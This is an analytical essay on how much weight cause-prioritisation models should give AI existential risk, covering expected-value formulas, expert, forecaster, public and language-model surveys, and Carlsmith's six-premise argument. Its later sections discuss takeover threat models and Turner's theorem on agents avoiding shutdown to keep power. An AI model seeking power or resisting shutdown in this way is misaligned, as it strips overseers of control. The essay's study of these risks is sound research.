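# Should cause prioritisation give AI existential risk a weight near zero?

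## What a weight on AI existential risk is and where it enters a model

Cause prioritisation compares problem areas by how much good additional money or work in each would do. Most people who do this with explicit models come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. They usually compare three groups of causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that builds such models, set out these groups in its 2023 CURVE sequence of reports. A donor might choose between malaria bednets, a campaign to get hens out of cages, and research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

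No single unit measures all three directly. For human health, modellers often count disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of full health. To include hens or shrimps, they need a welfare range, an estimate of how much better or worse an animal's life can go compared with a human's. To value work against a catastrophe, they also need a probability, because the money only reduces the chance of an event that might never have happened. The weight on AI existential risk is, to a first approximation, that probability.

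The weight given to AI existential risk can change how causes rank. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* recounts how the careers organisation began with global poverty, moved on to factory farming, and then took up existential risks because future generations could vastly outnumber the people alive today. It now places the risks of advanced AI among the most pressing problems. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is close to impossible would follow this reasoning only part of the way, perhaps as far as engineered pandemics. Explicit comparison of causes is still rare, even among people who care about it. In its May 2026 post launching a fund that gives across causes, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of the movement's prioritisation resources in 2025 went into comparing specific projects across causes.

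### Existential catastrophe is wider than extinction

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of such a loss without extinction. In one, the survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. In another, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. People go on living in both cases, but for as long as humanity lasts they are far fewer or far worse off than they could have been.

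Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so Greaves counts only premature extinction. She also does not treat the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of being as a loss in itself, provided the successor has the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. An AI successor could in principle meet that condition.

80,000 Hours uses an example to show why people separate existential catastrophes from other enormous disasters. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only the present counts, but very much worse if future generations count too. That last judgement depends on a view in population ethics. Greaves notes that it follows naturally if the goodness of a state of affairs is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives.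 The implications of "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, are less clear. She adds that people who doubt that extinction would be so bad would probably still count something like a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

AI existential risk is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a stated period. The period matters because 10% by 2035 is a different claim from 10% by 2100. It also matters which outcomes count as existential, since a person can put AI-caused extinction near zero and still give a sizeable probability to permanent disempowerment.

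### The formula and the break-even probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the credence that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. With no further spending, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Suppose that spending *C* dollars removes a share *r* of the risk. The probability falls to *p* × (1 − *r*), the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, and the difference between the two expected losses is what the money bought. Dividing by the cost gives

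good per dollar of AI safety work = *p* × *r* × *L* / *C*

A donor wants to know the marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar given what is already being spent. So *r* and *C* have to describe additional funding, not the field's best past project. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that, in general, the hundredth million dollars does less good than the first.

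Now let *b* be the good per dollar of the comparison cause, in the same unit as *L*. If a charity can save a child's life for $3,000, the figure 80,000 Hours takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, then *b* is one three-thousandth of a life per dollar. AI safety work and the comparison cause tie when *p* × *r* × *L* / *C* = *b*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability, the level of AI risk at which the two do equal good per dollar:

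*p*\* = *b* × *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The ratio *p* / *p*\* is also how many times as good AI safety work is as the alternative. Two people whose values of *p* differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore agree about where the next dollar should go, as long as both values are above *p*\* or both are below it. *p*\* can also exceed 1, in which case no credence would put AI safety ahead.

Published models often divide the numerator differently. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) uses the change in the probability of catastrophe, the value of the future if catastrophe does not happen, and the cost. Her change in probability equals *p* × *r*, and she gives it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. She reports that surveyed researchers in the field typically estimate that an effective project reduces the probability by 0.1 to 10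 basis points per billion dollars.

This convention makes *p* easy to overlook. One basis point might be a thousandth of a 10% risk, or all of a 0.01% risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.001% cannot use the one-basis-point figure, because there is only a tenth of a basis point to remove.

Like *p*, *L* is not fixed. Clatterbuck relays an argument from the philosophers Toby Ord and David Thorstad that a high background level of risk makes *L* smaller, because surviving one catastrophe secures a shorter future if others are likely to follow. The time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period, makes *L* larger. Her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán modelled different combinations of risk and value growth, and found that a future with a time of perils and value that grows with the cube of time was 110 million times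 as valuable as one with constant risk and constant value.

### Five things "zero weight" can mean

A person who gives AI existential risk "zero weight" may be setting any of several terms to zero, and the formula needs two more letters to show them all. Let *w* be a decision weight, equal to 1 for someone who simply maximises expected value. Let *d* be the AI discount, a percentage cut to the estimated value of work outside AI, because AI might end or overtake its benefits. AI safety work comes out ahead when

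*w* × *p* × *r* × *L* / *C* > *b* × (1 − *d*)

In its plainest sense, a weight near zero means a credence of zero or near zero that AI will cause such a catastrophe in the period. That lowers *p*, and the left-hand side falls in proportion. Surveys, base rates and observations of AI systems are mostly evidence about *p*.

Someone else may think the danger is real but that money cannot reduce it, which is a claim about *r*. The expected *r* can also be tiny because the work might backfire. In one scenario Clatterbuck describes, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect it has is 55% likely to be good. The scenario assumes that a bad effect would be smaller than a good one. If the two were equally large, the expected reduction would be 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2% of what the project achieves when it works. With equal sizes, if the chance of a good effect were below 50%,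 the expected effect would be harmful, whatever *p* is.

Giving no weight to far-future people shrinks *L* enormously, but not to zero, since an extinction event would still kill everyone alive. The model then counts only present people, and whether AI safety remains a priority depends on the other terms. This change to *L* can still reorder a ranking by itself. Rethink Priorities' donor model lets users weight benefits by when they arrive, without changing *p*. A member of its staff confirmed to a commenter on the launch post that any weight meaningfully above zero on the period beyond 500 years gives catastrophe prevention very large scores compared with a weight of zero.

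A decision rule that ignores small probabilities can set *w* to zero. The CURVE introduction illustrates the rule's appeal with a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. Expected value maximisation seems to recommend handing over the wallet. For AI safety, the rule's effect depends on which probability it is applied to. A donor might put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, which is not small. If safety work reduces that risk by one basis point per billion dollars, the donor's $1,000 changes the outcome with a probability of one in ten billion. The rule therefore excludes AI safety if it is applied to the effect of the donor's contribution, but not if it is applied to the probability of catastrophe.

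*p*, *r*, *L* and *w* all multiply the value of AI safety work, so lowering any of them lowers its score and, if the score falls far enough, its rank. The AI discount, *d*, is on the other side of the inequality and reduces the estimated value of other causes. A discount of 0% leaves both those values and the AI safety score unchanged. Raising *d* helps AI safety in the comparison, and at 100% AI safety outranks the other causes with any positive score.

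The two readings of "zero" are easy to confuse. The Donor Compass, a quiz built on Rethink Priorities' model, asked users for this discount and explained that "0% means no adjustment". A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* pointed out that someone answering quickly might think 0% means placing no value on reducing AI risk. A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* rules out that reading, because the AI fund still scores about 10<sup>30</sup> with the discount at 0, compared with about 20,000 for GiveWell.

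AI existential risk has a legitimate place on the right-hand side, because a catastrophe would cut short the benefits of everything else. Michael, a researcher at Giving What We Can, converted Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk from all sources over a century into a yearly discount of about 0.2%. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, it reduces a benefit ten years away by less than 2%, but the reduction would be far larger if the risk were concentrated in the next decade.

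Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* uses a separate calculation for the possibility that extinction cuts a fund's impact short. For AI's other effects, it describes a multiplier for each fund, which can fall below 1 if AI undermines the fund's work or rise above 1 if, for example, AI speeds up its research.

A person with *p* near zero therefore has little reason to discount the benefits of other causes for extinction risk. But a discount near 0% does not imply that *p* is near zero, because someone worried about AI may reasonably choose one for a charity whose benefits come quickly. In the Donor Compass walkthrough, for example, about 90% of GiveWell's illustrative life-saving effect falls within the first five years.

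### Exactly zero and nearly zero

Bayes' rule gives the credence a person should have in a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

If P(*H*) is exactly zero, Bayes' rule gives zero for any evidence to which it applies. Someone who started at zero would have to go on thinking an AI catastrophe impossible even while watching one begin. By contrast, someone who started at one in a million could be persuaded by strong evidence. Evidence a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise their credence to about one in a thousand, and a second, independent piece of the same strength would raise it to about one half.

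The stakes, *L*, behave similarly. Zero times any finite *L* is zero, but for any positive *p*, however small, and any positive *r*, a large enough *L* ranks AI safety above the comparison cause. I suspect this is much of the appeal of writing zero.

 It protects a ranking from arguments that rely on enormous stakes, and the price is that no evidence can get in either.

Few people who write zero probably mean it literally. A commenter on the fund's launch post raised a similar issue about animals, objecting that the quiz answer "Only humans matter" requires every animal to have a probability of sentience of exactly 0. The next answer up set the welfare range of shrimps at 0.1% of a human's. His best guess was far lower than that but above zero, and the quiz had no option in between.

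A near-zero weight is one so small that replacing it with exactly zero leaves the model's ranking of causes unchanged. Whether a credence qualifies depends on the rest of the model. Lowering it a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%, changes the order of two causes only if *p*\* lies between those values. If *L* includes only people now alive and *r* is modest, 0.001% might well be near-zero. It would not be in the Donor Compass example, where the AI fund's score is about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> times GiveWell's. If that score is proportional to *p*, dividing *p* by a million would still leave the AI fund ahead by more than 10<sup>19</sup> to one. Rounding *p* to 0 is harmless when *p* is far below *p*\*, but this needs checking again whenever someone changes *b*, *r*, *C* or *L*.

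## How likely forecasters, researchers and the public say AI catastrophe is

To compare causes, a donor needs a value for *p*, the credence that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Nobody can measure *p* directly, so people can only ask for opinions. AI researchers, forecasters, members of the public and, most recently, language models have all answered some version of the question. Because the answers are opinions about something that has never happened, a donor can't use them to establish *p*, but they do show how unusual it would be to set it at zero.

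### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of AI researchers, all led by Katja Grace. Its *FAQ* dates them to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the third took place in October 2023 and had 2,778 respondents. All of them had published at leading AI venues, according to the resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

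In its most generally worded question, AI Impacts asked how probable it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which used these answers as a benchmark, reports that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. So at least about 5% of respondents, or some 66 people, gave 0% or a number that rounds to it, and about as many gave 70% or more.

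The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The median describes the typical researcher, but expected loss is proportional to *p*, so a donor who thinks each respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean. The 66 zeros hardly affect the mean, which would have risen by 0.05 percentage points if they had all been 1% instead.

AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the same general wording. Across three wordings, 1,489 researchers gave a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of them giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. Portfolio gives no breakdown below 10%, so the other 49% could have given any answer from zero to just under 10%.

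The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, so the doubling exaggerates the change in opinion. People estimating a probability like this tend to pick round numbers, such as 5% or 10%, so the median stays at one round number until enough answers shift, then jumps to the next.

AI Impacts got replies from only about 10% of the 19,874 addresses it wrote to, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer than their colleagues. Even if everyone who did not answer the risk question thought the probability was exactly zero, an assumption I find absurd, the mean over all the addresses would be 18.2% × 1,489 / 19,874, or about 1.4%. The sample may also underrepresent worried researchers in places. Portfolio reports the survey team's view that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

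Researchers report more concern about other harms from AI than about extinction. In the same survey, 83% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Someone can consistently give extinction a 5% probability and worry more about deepfakes. Still, these results make me a little less sure that every 5% estimate was carefully considered.

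A smaller, more recent poll comes closer to measuring how many researchers rule out the danger. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Of those surveyed, 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8%, about eight people, found it not at all plausible. A "major risk" may fall well short of an existential catastrophe, so the share who rule out an existential catastrophe could be larger.

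### Superforecasters and domain experts

Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions, as well as specialists in particular risks for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, as it explains in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

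In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. These figures come from a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The two groups ended the tournament almost as far apart as they began, despite having months to argue with each other. Both figures cover only extinction, so anyone who uses 0.38% as a value for *p* has to add something for futures in which people survive under permanent AI control.

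In a later study, the institute paired people who were worried about AI with people who were not. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would do the most to change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty, so most of the disagreement should persist over the next few years. The sceptics, whom the institute had brought in to represent the low side, still gave a probability of roughly 1 in 800.

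The institute's 2026 panel of experts faced a different question. It concerned a global catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June for two imagined worlds. In one, AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other it is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

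| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far less severe than extinction, and civilisation might well recover from it. If only one such catastrophe in a hundred were existential, a 2% chance of catastrophe would mean a 0.02% chance of an existential one. But the question also excludes any takeover that leaves most people alive, so the panel's figures are neither an upper nor a lower limit on *p*. The experts' estimates depend heavily on the pace of AI progress, with the risk by 2100 five times higher in the rapid world than in the slow one.

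### How the tournament's near-term forecasts turned out

The superforecasters' low figure carries weight because of their record, so their accuracy on AI matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. They covered AI benchmarks and other subjects, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Across all 38, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate.

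Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while domain experts had given them 24.6%.

That measure covers only advances that happened. A forecaster who gave every possible advance a 100% chance would get a perfect score, so the measure alone cannot show that the experts were better calibrated. The AI questions are also not independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of models can settle several benchmark questions at once. I would still count the result against the superforecasters, whose low averages fit a general habit of expecting AI to progress slowly.

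Two crude corrections suggest how far that should shift the superforecasters' 0.38%. One triples the odds, because an average of 9.7% is odds of about 0.11 to 1 and 24.6% is about 0.33 to 1. This gives a little over 1%. The other multiplies 0.38% by five, the factor between the 2026 panel's slow and rapid worlds, which gives about 1.9%. Neither has much theory behind it, but even a generous allowance for having misjudged the pace of AI leaves the superforecasters at one or two percent, well short of the concerned group's 20%. The rest of the gap must come from different views of what capable AI would do, which benchmark questions do not test.

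The record also doesn't show that anyone is accurate at such low probabilities. Out of 100 unrelated events that each have a 3% chance, about three should happen. If each has a 0.38% chance, the expected number is less than one. Distinguishing these probabilities with any confidence would take a few hundred resolved questions about such unlikely events, and the tournament had 38 resolved questions of all kinds.

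Waiting will not do much to show which group is right either. The superforecasters put the chance of no AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 99.62%, and the experts put it at 97%. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.03, so more than seventy years of survival would be only very slight evidence that the superforecasters had been right. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a similar problem with forecasts of human-level AI, where experts know the technology but have no track record on that question against which to calibrate their forecasts.

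### Audiences, public polls and language models

People who chose to attend a talk about the danger gave much higher estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of roughly 180 attendees completed a survey both before and after. The survey used the AI Impacts question with seven answer bands and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band after it.

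The median makes the change look larger than it was. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the starting level is better evidence of who attends such an event than of the risk from AI. They add that people who have just heard an argument for the risk may feel some pressure to report a higher number.

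The survey's lowest band was "under 5%", so its results can't distinguish near-zero estimates from estimates of 4%. Its most useful result may be that respondents with little earlier exposure to the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points in about an hour. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Individuals who publish their own estimates are also self-selected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The campaigning research group Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies, some of whom give figures of 10% or about 50%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them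 through its own contacts and says that they are not a representative sample.

Pollsters avoid this problem by sampling the general public, but they seldom ask for a probability. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The remaining 37% saw less risk or had no view. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) notes that the poll was conducted while warnings from current and former staff of the AI company Anthropic were in the headlines. A "moderate risk" might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, so I would not derive a value of *p* from either poll.

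Language models gave the most uniform answers. On 6 November 2026 Kauk put the general AI Impacts question, word for word, to models from 33 developers, and analysed the answers of 241 models. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. The typical answer was 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest.

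The 241 models' answers are not independent opinions. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and their developers trained them further in how to answer. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the errors of any two out of *n* sources have a correlation of ρ, averaging all of them reduces error only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 241 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Even those two might be repeating what researchers had already said, so a donor who has taken the surveys into account should hardly change their estimate.

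Human estimates have a milder form of the same problem. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of published estimates up to May 2020, warned that many of the people in it had probably seen each other's numbers. One entry is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. Christiano said of it, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

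### What the form of a question does to the answer

Researchers' answers about AI can change a great deal with the wording, even between descriptions that sound close to equivalent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was more than 69 years earlier than the median date for the automation of all labour. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years.

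Answers to the risk questions have been much more consistent. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance, according to a passage from the paper quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The mean estimate was 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% with a limit of 100 years. When another question asked respondents to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 38% gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes. The typical answer was not near zero in any of these versions.

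Changing the event being forecast matters more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" in the study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and an event of that size could leave humanity's long-term prospects unchanged. Using such a figure as the probability of extinction makes *p* far too large.

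Very small probabilities are hard to collect in any format. A respondent who believes the risk is 1 in 50,000 must type 0.002% or, if only whole percentages are allowed, choose between 0% and 1%, which is 500 times too high. Asking for odds ("1 in how many?") makes small probabilities easy to write, perhaps too easy. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and a blank after "1 in" may lead people to write a big number. If the same group gave 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other, I would conclude that most of its members had no settled belief at that level of detail.

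I think this is the best reason for a sceptic to distrust the surveys. A researcher who writes 5% may mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and might have accepted 0.1% if the form had suggested it. The objection is weaker against the 26% of researchers who gave at least 25% in 2024, because nobody writes 25% to mean practically never. If those researchers meant what they wrote and everyone else in the sample believed the chance was zero, the mean would still be at least 6.5%. The objection is also weaker against superforecasters, who are practised with small probabilities and gave 0.38%.

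### Which credences the surveys make reasonable

Typical estimates of the chance of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI run from about 0.1% to about 20%, excluding groups recruited through an event about the danger. Both extremes come from the study that deliberately paired sceptics with worried experts. The tournament's superforecasters (0.38%), its experts (3%) and the AI Impacts researchers (5–10%) fall in between. I would treat anything from 0.1% to 20% as a reasonable credence for someone who has only the surveys to go on, and would put my own best guess in the low single digits.

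Where a donor ends up inside the range depends partly on how they combine the answers. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives more pull to very low answers, is about 1.7%. (It also has the awkward property that a single answer of exactly zero drags the whole group to zero.)

No group's median estimate is close to zero or to figures like one in a million, though some individuals do give such estimates, including perhaps one AI researcher in twenty. A donor who thinks the risk is either zero or 5%, the median researcher's estimate in 2023, would have to be 99.98% sure of zero to reach an average of 0.001%. Surveys in which experts and forecasters disagree this much cannot justify that confidence. Only an argument that AI could not, or would not, kill or permanently disempower humanity could justify it, and the argument would have to be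 good enough to reject the estimates of nearly everyone who answered.

A credence of 0.1%, the bottom of the range, could still have the same effect as a near-zero weight in a model whose break-even probability is above 0.1%.

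## The main reasons for thinking AI will not cause extinction

Researchers have begun to collect the reasons people give for fearing or dismissing an AI catastrophe. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast. The models extracted each guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind them. Two people checked 200 of these chains and had no reservations about 196.

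Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The most common reason for optimism, given by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Eight speakers thought the danger came from people misusing AI, not from AI acting on its own. Five said AI would have no motive to threaten anyone, because the human urge to dominate comes from natural selection, whereas AI is designed. Four trusted human oversight and safeguards. Only one speaker gave the reason that bears most directly on extinction, which is that AI could hardly kill everyone because it would depend on human infrastructure and would fail with it while some people survived.

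The second most common reason, which concerns misuse, does little to lower estimates of AI existential risk, because a permanent dictatorship built on AI would also count as an existential catastrophe. Seven of the pessimistic speakers feared something like this.

Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified the premises where each pair first disagreed. About two-thirds of these root disagreements were about cause and effect or forecasts, and only 11% were about values. One pair matched Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who hold opposite extreme views on the size of the risk. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a catastrophic failure.

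Members of the public seem to reason differently. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities polled American adults on a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those polled, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons a new sample gave for their answers. Only 8.8% of those who disagreed said that AI would stay under human control, and 5% said that it was not capable of causing harm. Because the statement is about priorities, the 26% is a poor guide to how many people think the risk is near zero.

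### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for worry into six premises and gives a credence for each. This makes it easier to work out how much each reason for doubt lowers the risk, which a list of reasons does not show. Carlsmith wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

Carlsmith's argument concerns capable agents, meaning AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. In this argument, a capable agent is misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

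The table gives his credence in each premise for 2070, given that the premises above it are true. The last two columns show what would reduce the overall risk to 0.01%.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | If only this premise changes | If all six fall by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building capable agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 0.13% | 23% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.16% | 28% |
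| 3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.08% | 14% |
| 4. Some agents in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.13% | 23% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.08% | 14% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.18% | 34% |

His credences multiply to about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision, and when he tried low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

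A risk of 0.01% is about 514 times smaller than the product of Carlsmith's six credences. Someone who reaches that figure by rejecting a single premise must be almost certain that the premise is false. For example, someone who changes only the credence in premise 5 must be more than 99.9% sure that a trillion-dollar AI disaster would stop short of permanent human disempowerment. Spreading the doubt across all six premises requires much less confidence, because dividing each credence by about 2.8 is enough.

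AI has advanced so far since 2021 that many people would now accept the first two premises. If both are set to 100%, the probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9%. All four would have to fall to about 10% each to bring the product down to 0.01%.

Carlsmith's product also excludes people using AI to seize power and misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. Even someone who puts the product at zero still has to add some probability for those dangers.

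### Capable agents may be far off, or spread slowly

The podcast guests' favourite argument is against premise 1. Its strong form is that today's methods will never produce capable agents, so some new breakthrough must come first. Carlsmith allowed for this by giving a 35% chance that such agents would not be feasible by 2070. Raising that to 90% lowers the product of his probabilities to 0.8%. Lowering it to 0.01% this way requires 99.87% confidence that such agents would not be feasible by then, which was hard to defend in 2021 and is harder to defend now.

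In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did. Organisations get limited use from a new technology until they have rebuilt their work around it, and they adopt it cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, striking test results are weak evidence of how soon AI will be running power grids or armies.

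This is a good argument against a sudden catastrophe. It's less clear how much it should lower estimates of the risk over fifty years, because a slow process can still finish in that time. An AI system might also be dangerous without spreading through the whole economy. Hospitals could take twenty years to adopt capable agents while a few AI companies and governments use them heavily from the start.

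Slow progress in AI capability helps mainly by giving people time to study weak systems before they have to live with strong ones, and to write rules in response to real accidents. That makes premises 4 and 5 less likely, but only if people use the time well.

### Capable agents may not seek power

The argument for premises 3 and 4 relies on a claim called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning conflates three claims, each much stronger than the last.

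The most modest claim is that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Thorstad calls this Goal Realization and does not dispute it. Goal Pursuit is the further claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. This does not follow from Goal Realization, because an agent usually cares about several things at once. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

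Even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support the fear of catastrophe, since most people pursue some money and power without doing anyone much harm. That fear requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Some researchers have tried to prove something close to this mathematically. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

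Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state, *V*\* is the total discounted reward from acting as well as possible from that state on, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Power is therefore the ability to reach good states later, whichever states turn out to be good.

Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose a patient agent can either accept permanent shutdown, a single state, or move among nine other states and settle in whichever it likes best. If the ten rewards are all different, a random shuffle puts the highest one outside shutdown nine times out of ten. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under most goals.

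Thorstad has three objections. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and "power" in it means only being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent devoted to benefiting humanity would seek that kind of power too.

His second objection imagines a place called Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the outside world has nine, about 91% of shuffles put the highest reward in Dreamland. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter and stay, so the danger would be easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead notice that the 90 states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

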